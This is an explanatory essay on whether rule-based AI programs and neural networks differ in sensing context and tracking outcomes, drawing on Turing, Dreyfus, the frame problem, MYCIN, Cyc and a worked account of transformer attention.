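# Do rule-based systems and neural networks differ in sensing context and tracking outcomes?

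## What would it mean for a machine to sense context or track outcomes?

Critics of AI have long complained that computers apply rules without grasping the situation and do not care how things turn out. They first made these complaints about programs of hand-written rules, the dominant kind of AI from the 1950s to the 1980s, and now make them about neural networks too, including language models. The two kinds of program work so differently that a complaint may be fair about one and wrong about the other.

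A rule-based system is a program that acts by applying if-then rules someone has stated explicitly. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts without a programmer choosing each value. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then, usually, to answer and act.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a program like a child's mind and then educating it. He left open how much to build in, and considered two options that are something like the two designs. One was to build in a complete system of logical inference. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine stores the fact that the teacher said so, combines it with the stored fact that everything the teacher says is true, and derives the order. The machine is built to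 then carry out the order. The other option was a machine with very little in it at the start, which a teacher would shape partly by reward and punishment. This is closer to a neural network in one respect, since nobody writes down in advance what the machine is to do.

For some decades, the logical option seemed to explain intelligence as well as offer a way to engineer it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, hypothesised that the human brain and a suitably programmed computer both produce intelligent behaviour by using formal rules to manipulate symbols, according to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician.

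### A refund request

Take an online shop that wants a program to decide on refunds. A programmer might write three rules, for the program to try in order:

1. If the item arrived damaged and the customer has sent a photograph, refund.
2. If the item is unopened and the request comes within 30 days of delivery, refund.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

A customer uses a kettle for five weeks, then reads that the manufacturer has recalled it because the base can catch fire. She asks for a refund on day 38. The kettle arrived undamaged, she has opened it, and the 30 days are over, so the program correctly applies rule 3 and refuses. The word "otherwise" covers every case the programmer did not foresee, so all of them get the same answer, chosen in advance. A fourth rule about recalls would handle the kettle, but the next unforeseen case would still fall under "otherwise". The programmer could also have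 ended the list with "otherwise, ask a member of staff". That is often the wiser design, but a person then handles the unforeseen case and the program gets no better at it.

Now suppose the shop trains a neural network instead, on thousands of past requests and the decisions that staff made about them. Training nudges the weights until the network's outputs come close to the staff's decisions. Along the way the network comes to compute intermediate quantities, usually called features, from the customer's message and the order record. A toy version with three features, each equal to 0 or 1, shows the principle:

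s = 0.5 − 2.0 × late − 0.5 × opened + 2.5 × hazard

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns s into a number between 0 and 1, and the shop pays when that number exceeds 0.5. For the recalled kettle, all three features equal 1, so s is 0.5, the output is about 0.62, and the shop pays. Without the hazard, s falls to −2.0 and the output to about 0.12, so the shop doesn't pay. A real network has millions or billions of weights, and its features can take intermediate values and have no labels.

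Nobody wrote a rule about recalls. The toy network gives the right answer because messages about dangerous goods resemble other messages that staff had answered with a refund. If the past requests had contained few dangerous goods, the weight on "hazard" would have stayed near zero and lateness would have decided the answer. The network might also be right for a bad reason. If people with broken goods tend to write angrily, training may have put the weight on anger, and a polite owner of a recalled kettle would get no refund. One correct refund does not show whether the network is responding to the hazard or the anger. Anyone who reads the three rules can work out the answer to the kettle case before it arises, but Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

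### Two senses of "context-free"

Context means the facts of a situation, stated or unstated, that affect which response is right. The recall is part of the context of the refund request even if the customer never mentions it, while the colour of the kettle normally is not. This definition depends on what counts as right, and people can disagree about that. A manager who cared only about this month's cash would leave out facts that a safety regulator would put first. Any test of whether a machine picks up context therefore needs some prior agreement about which answer is correct.

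The phrase "context-free" has two unrelated technical meanings. One comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory of formal grammars, in which a grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols until they form a sentence, and "context" means only the neighbouring symbols. A context-free rule has the form A → γ and applies to A whatever stands next to it. For example, "noun phrase" can become "article, noun" anywhere in the sentence. A context-sensitive rule has the form αAβ → αγβ, so A becomes γ only between α and β. Similarly, the English article "a" becomes "an" only before a vowel sound.

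The sense of "context" that matters for the complaint about computers comes from the Dreyfus brothers' work on how people learn skills. In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) writes that an instructor begins by breaking the task into context-free features, which "the beginner can recognize without the desired skill", and then gives rules for acting on them, "just like a computer following a program". A learner driver shifts to second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10. A novice at chess learns a fixed value for each piece, regardless of its position. Reading a dial takes no understanding of driving, which makes the gear rule easy to teach but also makes it fail, since the car stalls if the learner shifts that early on a hill or with a heavy load. Dreyfus contrasts the needle with the sound of a straining engine, which drivers learn to recognise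 from examples and which, he holds, no list of features adequately captures. Rousse and Dreyfus keep the definition of the novice's features almost unchanged in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*.

Chomsky's meaning of "context" differs from Hubert Dreyfus's, as the refund rules show. Rule 2 already checks two conditions together, and a programmer could make it check twenty. Its result would then depend heavily on what else is on the form, much as a context-sensitive grammar rule depends on neighbouring symbols. But a clerk could still check "unopened" and "within 30 days" on the first morning in the job. Adding conditions makes a rule more discriminating without changing the kind of fact it responds to. Dreyfus argued for decades that this limit is fatal. Whether he was right, and whether a network's learned features escape the limit, are separate questions.

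### Three relations to an outcome

The complaint about outcomes needs similar care, because a system can relate to the results of its actions in at least three ways.

In the weakest sense, a machine tracks outcomes if results shaped it during training. Reinforcement learning trains a system this way, by making actions more or less likely according to the reward that follows them. Turing described the same principle using reward and punishment signals. He taught one machine "a few things" with it, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also pointed out that if a teacher uses only rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would probably take many blows. Turing therefore wanted to add "unemotional" channels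 through which the teacher could give orders in a language.

A shop could train its refund network in this way, rewarding it whenever a decision led to no complaint. If the engineers then froze the weights, the network's decisions would still reflect past results but would not adjust to new ones. If it refused a refund on Tuesday and the customer went to court, that would not affect its decisions on Wednesday. Rules can also reflect past results when a programmer rewrites them after a bad month, but in that case the programmer has done the learning.

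Adjusting to results while acting is a different ability. It belongs to agents, meaning systems that choose actions, receive the results and choose again. A program that sends a refund, receives notice that the bank has rejected it, and sends it another way is an agent, but one that just prints "refund" or "refuse" and stops hardly counts. Outcome tracking means adjusting actions to their results, or to what those results are now worth. Suppose a customer asked for a replacement kettle and has since bought one elsewhere. An agent that keeps contacting the courier is responding to every report about the parcel, but not to the fact that she no longer wants it.

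A system doesn't need a neural network to sense context or track outcomes. A thermostat switches the heating off when the room is warm enough, and a rule-based system can follow the rule "if the payment bounces, offer a voucher." A world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict how a situation will develop, can extend this ability. An agent with a world model could take account of a likely dispute before refusing a refund, instead of having to wait for the dispute to happen.

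The most demanding relation is concern, in which an outcome matters to the system itself, beyond its influence on what the system does. Turing did not claim this for his machine, writing that his definitions of reward and punishment "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". Knowing that a thermostat adjusts as it acts without any training, or that a frozen network has been trained but may not adjust to anything, does not settle whether anything matters to either system.

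### Turing's argument from informality

The idea that rules cannot cover every situation predates the programs that ran into the problem. Turing discussed it as the "argument from informality of behaviour", one of nine objections to the claim that machines might think. In his example, drivers must stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault makes both lights appear together. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may cause some further difficulty later. Turing agreed that it appears to be impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

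Turing rejected the step from there to the claim that people are not machines. As he reconstructed the argument, if each person had a definite set of rules of conduct to live by, people would be no better than machines, but there are no such rules, so people cannot be machines. He called the fallacy an undistributed middle. In this wording, logicians call it denying the antecedent, the mistake of reasoning that if rain makes the street wet, a street without rain must be dry. The argument fails because something might be a machine without having any rules of conduct.

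Turing suspected that the argument confused two ideas. Rules of conduct are precepts such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can be conscious of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Putting laws of behaviour into the argument makes it valid, because Turing granted that any machine of the relevant kind obeys such laws, so a person who obeyed none would not be such a machine. But the premise that people obey no such laws is then hard to establish, because only scientific observation could find them, and no amount of fruitless searching would show that there are none. Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Complete laws governed the program, but he defied anyone to learn enough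 about them from its replies to predict the next one.

Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of the AI of his day, made a similar distinction in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He accepted that physical laws might completely describe a human body, and that a computer could in principle simulate it from them, but he denied that such a description amounts to instructions the person follows. When someone picks a red square out of a set of coloured shapes, one can perhaps spell out the instruction "count the sides", but it is much harder to say what instruction would tell the person how to distinguish red from blue.

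The distinction applies to neural networks, which are computer programs and so run on exact rules of arithmetic. In the refund network, those rules serve as laws of behaviour. They determine every output, but none of them is a rule of conduct about kettles or dates. Turing asked a related question: how can a machine's rules change when it learns if they already describe everything it will do? He answered that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind", valid only for a time. Similarly, a network's training procedure can stay fixed while its weights change.

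Turing's reply only removes a reason for thinking that no machine could handle the unforeseen. It doesn't answer the objection to rule books, since Turing himself conceded that no one could finish writing one. It also doesn't show that a neural network handles the unforeseen well. Given red and green lights together, a trained network will produce some output, but whether that output is sensible depends on what training has made the network respond to.

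### Performance and mind

If a machine could handle the recalled kettle, the faulty traffic light and any other situation it met, we could still ask whether it understood them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates two claims that discussions of Turing often treat as one: that a computer could pass as a person in a demanding conversation, and that anything which passed would be intelligent. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other.

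Blockhead, a creature imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, illustrates the gap. It looks human, but it is controlled by a gigantic look-up tree with a programmed response for every input it could distinguish at every stage of its life. The tree is in effect the finished rule book that Turing thought nobody could write. No one could build Blockhead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a calculation that the number of table entries needed for a conversation of just 50 exchanges would be more than 22,000 digits long. In the thought experiment, though, Blockhead behaves exactly as a person would.

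We can ask two questions about any refund program, chess program or language model. The first is whether its response changes when a relevant fact changes and whether it adjusts when its actions turn out badly, which experiments can answer. The second is whether such performance amounts to understanding the situation or caring about the result, and more experiments may not be enough to answer that. For example, there is no disagreement about what Blockhead would do, but Block holds that it has the intelligence of a toaster, while according to the encyclopedia's entry this is less than obvious, since Blockhead does at least process information.

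## Why did explicit rules fail when the situation changed?

A shop might program the rule "If the manufacturer has recalled the item, refund it." This would refund a kettle that can catch fire, but also one recalled over a misprinted barcode. The programmer can add that the fault must be dangerous, but the program then needs a way to tell dangerous faults from harmless ones. That depends on further facts, such as who uses the kettle, since a loose lid is a nuisance to most people but a hazard to someone whose hands shake.

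Hubert Dreyfus generalised this difficulty into an argument about rules. Rules operate on features, such as "recalled" or "opened", but which features count, and what they count towards, depends on the situation. A further rule could settle that, but it would have to identify the situation by other features, and which of those count depends on a wider situation, so every rule needs another. Dreyfus concludes that "the AI worker is faced with a regress of contexts" (*What Computers Can't Do*, 1992 edition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*).

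People don't get stuck in this regress. Dreyfus inferred that they end it with know-how they have never stated as rules, which he thought depended on having a body and needs. *Dreyfus on AI* (Sharkey, 2023) recounts his remark that "stay near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when one astronaut says it to another on the moon. *What Computers Can't Do* gives the example of someone betting on a horse, who normally looks at its age, jockey and past races, although the result may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod. A programmer could add a fact about allergies, but a bettor who hears of the allergy can see that it matters without having had it on a list beforehand.

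The argument depends mostly on its third step, the assumption that a program can recognise a situation only through features that something else has already determined to be relevant. A defender of rules can answer that the regress stops early, at a few very general facts about people and physical things. Much of the symbolic AI of the following decades was in effect an attempt to test that answer.

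### From novice to expert

The Dreyfus brothers meant their five-stage account of skill to show what the unstated know-how looks like and how people acquire it. A driver approaching a bend on a wet road can illustrate the stages.

A novice slows to 20 miles an hour at every bend because the instructor said to, and reads the speed off the dial. With some experience, an advanced beginner also listens to the engine and follows looser maxims about when to change gear. Soon there are too many signs to attend to, so a competent driver chooses a goal, perhaps getting round safely even if it takes longer, and uses it to decide what to look at. This driver infers from the speed and the wet surface that the car is going too fast, then works out what to do. A proficient driver feels that the car is going too fast but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off, while an expert lifts off the accelerator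 without making a decision.

Learners take more responsibility for the outcome as they gain skill. A novice driver who follows the rule and skids can blame the rule. According to notes from a University of Houston talk, *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH* (1998), Dreyfus held that competent performers have taken responsibility for success or disaster, so their performance now involves risk, hope and threat. He and his brother thought that learners who stay detached and keep to their rules don't progress beyond competence.

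If the model is right, beginners rely on rules and experts no longer do, so an engineer who interviews an expert and writes down the resulting rules has recorded roughly what the expert would tell a beginner. But the psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy object that there is no evidence for distinct stages, and that experts often do reason slowly, as when chess players search several moves ahead. Even if experts consult no rules, a set of rules might still reproduce what they do, so an expert's inability to state a rule is weak evidence that none exists.

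### The frame problem in logic

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted computers to reason about actions in formal logic, described a narrower difficulty that they called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two formulae. One states that an object painted a certain colour ends up that colour, and the other that an object moved to a certain place ends up there.

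Suppose a red object is in the house, and a robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. But a program using the two formulae can derive only that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

The programmer can fill the gap with "frame axioms", which state what each action does not change. For example, one axiom might state that moving an object does not change its colour. With M actions and N properties, this takes nearly M × N axioms, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. A program with 100 actions and 500 properties would need close to 50,000 axioms, and almost all of them would be too obvious for a person to mention.

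It would be much shorter to use a default, which assumes that an action leaves a property alone unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. In everyday reasoning, people do withdraw conclusions when they learn something new. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of a 1984 lecture, McCarthy gives the example of someone who knows that McCarthy has a car and concludes that it would be sensible to ask him for a lift. The person drops this conclusion on learning that the car is being repaired, then returns to it on learning that the car will be ready in half an hour.

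McCarthy's own remedy was circumscription, a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. It assumes that a property, such as being able to fly, applies to as few things as the stated facts allow. A database can then record that birds and aeroplanes fly without also recording that camels don't. A programmer can add that penguins are an exception, and later add exceptions to that exception, without rewriting the existing entries. For actions, circumscription assumes as little change as the facts allow. The painted object stays blue in the garden because no fact implies otherwise, and a programmer can later add a formula for the case where the robot moves it into a pot of paint.

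Minimising change does not always single out the expected outcome. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. The expected story has one departure from the default, the victim's death. But a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives also has just one, so counting changes doesn't rule it out. Researchers later found formalisms that handle such cases, and the encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

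### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), used the same name for a wider problem, which he introduced with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but doesn't infer that the bomb will come out too. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. R1D1 is still making deductions when the bomb goes off, having just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

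Adding axioms can't fix the mistake R2D1's designers made. Dennett cites the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's point that every axiom in a logical system allows further conclusions. Axioms about relevance therefore leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add new ones about their irrelevance. The robot needs some way to leave most of its knowledge unexamined.

Better knowledge of the world wouldn't be enough either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 has the exact probability of every effect of its actions, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when it moves. The robot would still have to find the relevant probability in an endless list before the bomb explodes. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines this wider frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" are sensitive to relevance that depends on context.

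The solution to the logical problem determines what a program may conclude from the facts it consults, but not which facts it should consult. Many programs saved computation with a strategy known as "sleeping dogs", updating whatever an action directly changes and leaving the rest of their records alone. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard would then update the position of the cup but not of the spoon inside it. Whether the spoon matters depends on the job. If the robot is making tea, the important effect of lifting the cup is that the robot can now fill it, but if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, the important effect is that lifting the cup exposes the shelf underneath. Fast retrieval doesn't help much. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has decided to search for them.

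Some philosophers think the wider problem is overblown. Lormand (1990), in *Framing the frame problem*, argues that Dennett's version and two others only superficially resemble the frame problem of AI, and that slight variations on familiar AI methods easily solve all three. Others point out that people also overlook side-effects, so a robot that sometimes misses one is no worse off than we are. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but people's mistakes are mostly unlike R1's. A robot that stops considering effects after a fixed limit also still needs a good way to choose which ones to consider within that limit.

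Dennett was not hostile to AI. He thought Dreyfus had come close to the frame problem in his 1972 complaints without naming it. He also thought the problem faces anyone who wants to explain how people make even a midnight snack, since they have to explain how people use the right knowledge in time. AI researchers noticed it first because a computer starts with no knowledge, so they had to enter every banal fact themselves.

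### The cholera patient

MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) describes tests in which MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

MYCIN consisted of rules, each with a pattern and an action. A much simplified rule might be "if the organism is O and drug D kills O, recommend D." The program prompted the physician for symptoms, laboratory results and suspected organisms, and the physician typed single words or stock phrases in reply. When the answers matched a rule's pattern, the program filled in the variables and carried out the action, which could be another question or a recommendation. It attached measures of uncertainty to its diagnoses and could display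 its reasoning, so the physician could decide whether to accept it.

McCarthy then supposes that a physician tells MYCIN that the patient's intestines contain *Vibrio cholerae*, the bacterium that causes cholera. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the damaged intestines would keep losing fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over.

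McCarthy's list of what MYCIN's variables could stand for includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness, death, doctors or hospitals. The program represented a patient only as a set of answers. It never compared two patients, so it would have been hard to modify to learn from experience. Even with correct inferences about bacteria and antibiotics, MYCIN could not have concluded that this person was about to die.

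MYCIN also did not check the outcome of its advice. In another part of the lecture, *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy explains that its rules gave a treatment based on the information entered, but no prognosis. A physician couldn't ask it what would happen if the patient took penicillin. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of treatment, so past outcomes had shaped the advice. But the program did not predict the effect of the tetracycline or check the next morning whether the patient had improved.

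These two defects have different remedies. Adding the rule "if the organism is *Vibrio cholerae*, replace lost fluids" would supply the missing context and save this patient, but it would not help the program detect other omissions. The program could instead ask later about the patient's condition and give an instruction to call a physician if it was worse, which would require no knowledge of cholera. This might catch many omissions, but only those whose effects appear while there is still time to act.

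MYCIN failed more dangerously when a known term appeared in an unfamiliar setting than when the term itself was unknown. Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and when a user typed the name of a new bacterium, the program printed "unrecognized response", which at least showed the user that it couldn't help. Cholera was outside the infections MYCIN was built for, but cholera bacteria matched a pattern, so the program gave advice that looked the same as any other.

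McCarthy didn't present this as proof that the program was useless. He expected a physician to know that cholera patients need fluids, and thought it unclear whether MYCIN needed common sense if its users had it. But he doubted that rules of this form could represent common-sense knowledge in general. For example, people know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain why the dog barked when an intruder stepped on the gravel. A pattern-and-action rule captures such a fact for only one of these uses.

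### Scripts, planners and Cyc

One of symbolic AI's several answers to such failures was to store whole situations. Minsky called his versions "frames" (unrelated to the frame problem), and the AI researcher Roger Schank called his "scripts". A frame for a birthday party would list the usual features of parties and fill in defaults for anything unmentioned, such as a cake, unless later information contradicted them. This is a sensible way to limit what the program considers, as long as the party is typical. According to Dennett, when events took an unexpected turn, such systems couldn't recover gracefully from the misreading, and someone had to patch the script by hand. In a 2007 paper, Dreyfus objected that the program would need another frame to recognise that it was at a birthday party, which brought back the regress.

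Planning programs, unlike MYCIN, predicted the results of their actions. Shakey, an early robot at the research institute SRI, could work through all of its frame axioms because its surroundings were so bare. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson proposed a shortcut, which was to assume that an action changes only what its definition lists. Dennett objects that a robot planning this way would carry a plate to the table and predict that the turkey on it was still in the kitchen.

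Such a robot could still look at the table and find the turkey there. Dennett suspects that people work in much the same way, making sloppy plans and correcting them by checking their progress. A rule-based program could do this too, and would then need less foresight. But it must know what to check for, and checking doesn't help if the first mistake can't be undone, such as wheeling out the bomb.

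The most ambitious attempt to supply the missing knowledge was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team tried to write down common sense by hand, in a logical language with defaults and exceptions. They also divided the facts into "microtheories", sets that hold under shared assumptions, so that "there are no vampires" could be true in one and false in another about fiction. Microtheories were a direct attempt to write context into rules, but something still had to select the right one for each case, which was a concrete form of Dreyfus's question.

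In *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2013), Jarek Gryz calls Cyc's results "rather unimpressive" given the huge resources put into it. This judgement isn't based on a measurement, and a large store of facts can be useful in a narrow application even if it never amounts to common sense. Still, Cyc is the closest thing to a test of the hope that the regress would soon end, and it didn't produce a program that could cope with everyday situations in general.

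### A practical limit or an impossibility?

Critics accused Dreyfus early on of claiming more than he had shown. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a reply to his first attacks, the MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert wrote that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none would. Dreyfus's 1972 book did little to calm such critics. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books read it as saying that a computer could not conceivably reproduce certain features of human problem solving, such as a dim awareness that something ill-defined is relevant.

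Twenty years later, Dreyfus (1992) made a more modest claim in *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He wrote that the failure of the rule-based programme "does not mean that this sort of AI is impossible", and acknowledged that nobody had proved it impossible. But he thought the research had reached a dead end and saw no reason to expect it to recover.

His regress argument supports only the modest claim that at some point a program's rules will apply without anything having checked that they suit the situation. It doesn't show that the program must stop, because a computer can apply a rule without a second rule telling it how. MYCIN's rules ran to the end without getting stuck in a regress, and gave bad advice. How often unchecked rules go wrong, and how much work it takes to make that rare, are practical questions. A complete rule book, such as Blockhead's look-up tree, involves no contradiction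 but would be far too large to write.

Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules on the practical questions. They worked where someone could list the relevant facts in advance, as in chess or MYCIN's specialty, but elsewhere each repair covered only one more case. In *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), Schuering and Schmid conclude that even hybrid systems, which combine written knowledge with trained networks, have come closer to refuting him but have not fully done so. They argue from examples, such as Siri's answers about traffic, and ran no tests. Dreyfus and his brother wrote that their own model of skill "cried out for connectionist implementation". Connectionism was then the name for work on neural networks.

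## How does a neural network make its answer depend on context?

A hand-written rule applies to features that someone picked in advance, such as "opened" or "recalled". A language model instead computes, for each new text, how much each part should affect the others. This operation, called attention, works on lists of numbers that represent words.

### From fixed word vectors to contextual ones

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, one common program splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). These numbers are only labels, which the model uses to look up each token's vector in a table. A vector is a long list of numbers, and training adjusts these along with the model's other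 weights.

Earlier language programs often relied on such a table alone. Training on a large body of text gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so "loan" ends up near "mortgage" and far from "river". But these vectors are static, meaning each word has the same vector wherever it occurs. "Bank" has the same vector in "the river bank" as in "the bank refused the loan", so that vector has to blend the two senses.

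To separate a word's senses, a network has to combine the word with its neighbours. Recurrent neural networks, the dominant design for language until the late 2010s, processed one word at a time and updated a summary of fixed size, so by the end of a novel the summary had lost or compressed much of the early chapters. The transformer, a 2017 design that underlies today's language models, keeps a vector for every token and recomputes each one using the others, which makes the vectors contextual. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" starts with features of both sport and animals, and may lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier in the text.

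### Attention, with numbers

The transformer recomputes the vectors with this formula:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d)V

Suppose a text has n tokens, and X is a table with their vectors as its n rows. The model multiplies X by three tables of weights to get Q, K and V, which also have one row per token. Engineers call a token's row in Q its query, its row in K its key, and its row in V its value. Queries and keys determine how much each token contributes, and the values are what it contributes. The rest of the formula works as follows:

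- QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. (The ᵀ means that K is turned on its side so that the multiplication works.) To get a dot product, multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add the results.
- d is the number of entries in each query or key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the vectors are long.
- Softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
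- Multiplying by V gives each token an average of the values, weighted by those shares.

A toy version needs only two entries per vector, one for water and one for money. Let "river" be (2, 0), "loan" (0, 2), "the" (0, 0) and "bank" (1, 1), which is evenly split. To keep the sums short, assume that the three tables of weights leave vectors unchanged, so each token's query, key and value all equal its vector. The new vector for "bank" in "the river bank" then comes from these numbers:

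| Token | Dot product with "bank" | Divided by √2 | e to that power | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.108 |
| river | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.446 |
| bank | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.446 |

The result is 0.108 × (0, 0) + 0.446 × (2, 0) + 0.446 × (1, 1), or about (1.34, 0.45). "Bank" has moved towards "river", and its water entry is now three times its money entry. In "the loan bank" the same calculation gives (0.45, 1.34).

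A real model adds this result to the token's old vector instead of replacing it. It runs many such calculations in parallel, with different tables of weights, and repeats this through many layers. It also needs separate information about word order, which the formula ignores. In most language models a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so "bank" in "the bank refused the loan" stays ambiguous until the model combines it with "loan" in the vector for a later word. The model uses the last token's vector to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

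The model uses the same stored tables of weights for both phrases, but it calculates the shares from the text each time. In the toy refund network, a hazard added 2.5 to the score whatever else the message contained. With attention, the effect of "recalled" on the vector for "kettle" can depend on whether the message goes on to mention a fire or a misprinted barcode.

Attention therefore gives a partial answer to Dreyfus's regress, in which every rule needed another to determine when its features count. The model scores all the pairs of tokens and stops, without consulting a higher rule. It also avoids the problem of Dennett's third robot, which was still listing things to ignore when the bomb went off, because a text of a given length takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so 1,000 tokens have up to a million pairs and 10,000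 tokens have up to 100 million. The model can also finish the calculation on time and still give the largest share of attention to the wrong word.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Engineers normally freeze a language model's weights before people use it. As Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains, the model then doesn't keep learning from its conversations. Yet its behaviour can change within a single one. Suppose a shop sorts its messages under code names that only its staff know, and gives the model this text to continue:

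"The lid was cracked" → heron

"I ordered two by mistake" → otter

"It sparks when I plug it in" → heron

"My sister already has one" →

A capable model will very probably continue with "otter". If the shop swaps the two code names in the examples, the same model with the same weights will very probably produce "heron". Researchers call this in-context learning, because examples in the prompt, the text the model receives, partly replace training.

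Attention is one way a network can make its answer depend on context. An early layer can copy information about the cracked lid into the vector for the "heron" that follows it. At the last arrow, a later layer can give the largest shares of attention to code names whose messages resemble the new one. It is harder to establish which mechanism a large model uses in a particular case.

The effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can process at once. The window can hold the company's instructions, the conversation so far, documents fetched by other software, and the model's own output, including any reasoning it writes before its answer. Lin compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the weights, which hold a compressed and incomplete version of the training data, and from any logs or customer profiles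 that the product around the model keeps. Those records affect an answer only when software copies them into the window.

If the manufacturer announced the kettle's recall after the model's training ended, the weights contain nothing about it. The recall can still affect the answer if the customer mentions it, or if software searches for recalls and adds the notice to the prompt. Otherwise, the prompt has no words about the recall for attention to weight. Lin reports that adding search results to the prompt raised the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 32.6 to 49.0% on FreshQA, a set of factual questions. The context window also leaves out anything that nobody has recorded, such as a smell of scorched plastic in the customer's kitchen.

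### Is a network only a larger set of rules?

Since all of this is fixed arithmetic, a sceptic could say that a network is a rule-based system with a very large number of rules. For one common kind of network, this is almost literally true. Its units compute a weighted sum z and then output z if it is positive and 0 if it isn't, which mathematicians write as max(0, z). They call such units piecewise linear, because a graph of the output consists of straight pieces. Here is a refund network with one such unit, where "hazard" runs from 0 to 1 and "late" is the number of weeks past the deadline:

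s = max(0, 3 × hazard − late) − 0.5

The shop pays if s is above 0. The recalled kettle has a hazard of 1 and is eight days late, or about 1.1 weeks, so s is about 1.4 and the shop pays. Two rules do exactly the same job:

1. If 3 × hazard − late is above 0, then s = 3 × hazard − late − 0.5.
2. Otherwise, s = −0.5.

A second unit can split each of these rules in two, and a third can split them again. This produces a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests with a formula at the end of each branch. Each unit is either on or off, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ branches. Twenty units allow about a million, and 300 allow more than 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many combinations of on and off units can never occur, but a large network's tree is still far too big to write down.

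Attention doesn't fit this scheme exactly, because softmax follows a curve and the formula multiplies parts of the input together. But a context window can hold only a finite number of different texts, so in principle someone could replace the whole model with a table that lists the next-token probabilities for each text, much like Blockhead's look-up tree.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus conceded a version of this point in their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. For each unit just above the inputs, we can list all the input patterns that switch it on and name that set, then do the same for the units above. The network then appears to follow rules about the named sets, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus called "highly abstract features". They thought this conceded very little, because teaching the network one more association would change what some units respond to, and the names would no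 longer fit.

The objection shows that networks are mechanical too, which Turing's distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour already allowed for. The two kinds of program still differ in what their rules test. Someone at the shop chose "unopened" as a test because it seemed relevant. In a large network's tree, each test checks whether a weighted sum of perhaps thousands of numbers is above zero. Nobody chose these sums, and nobody could have written the tree before training set the weights.

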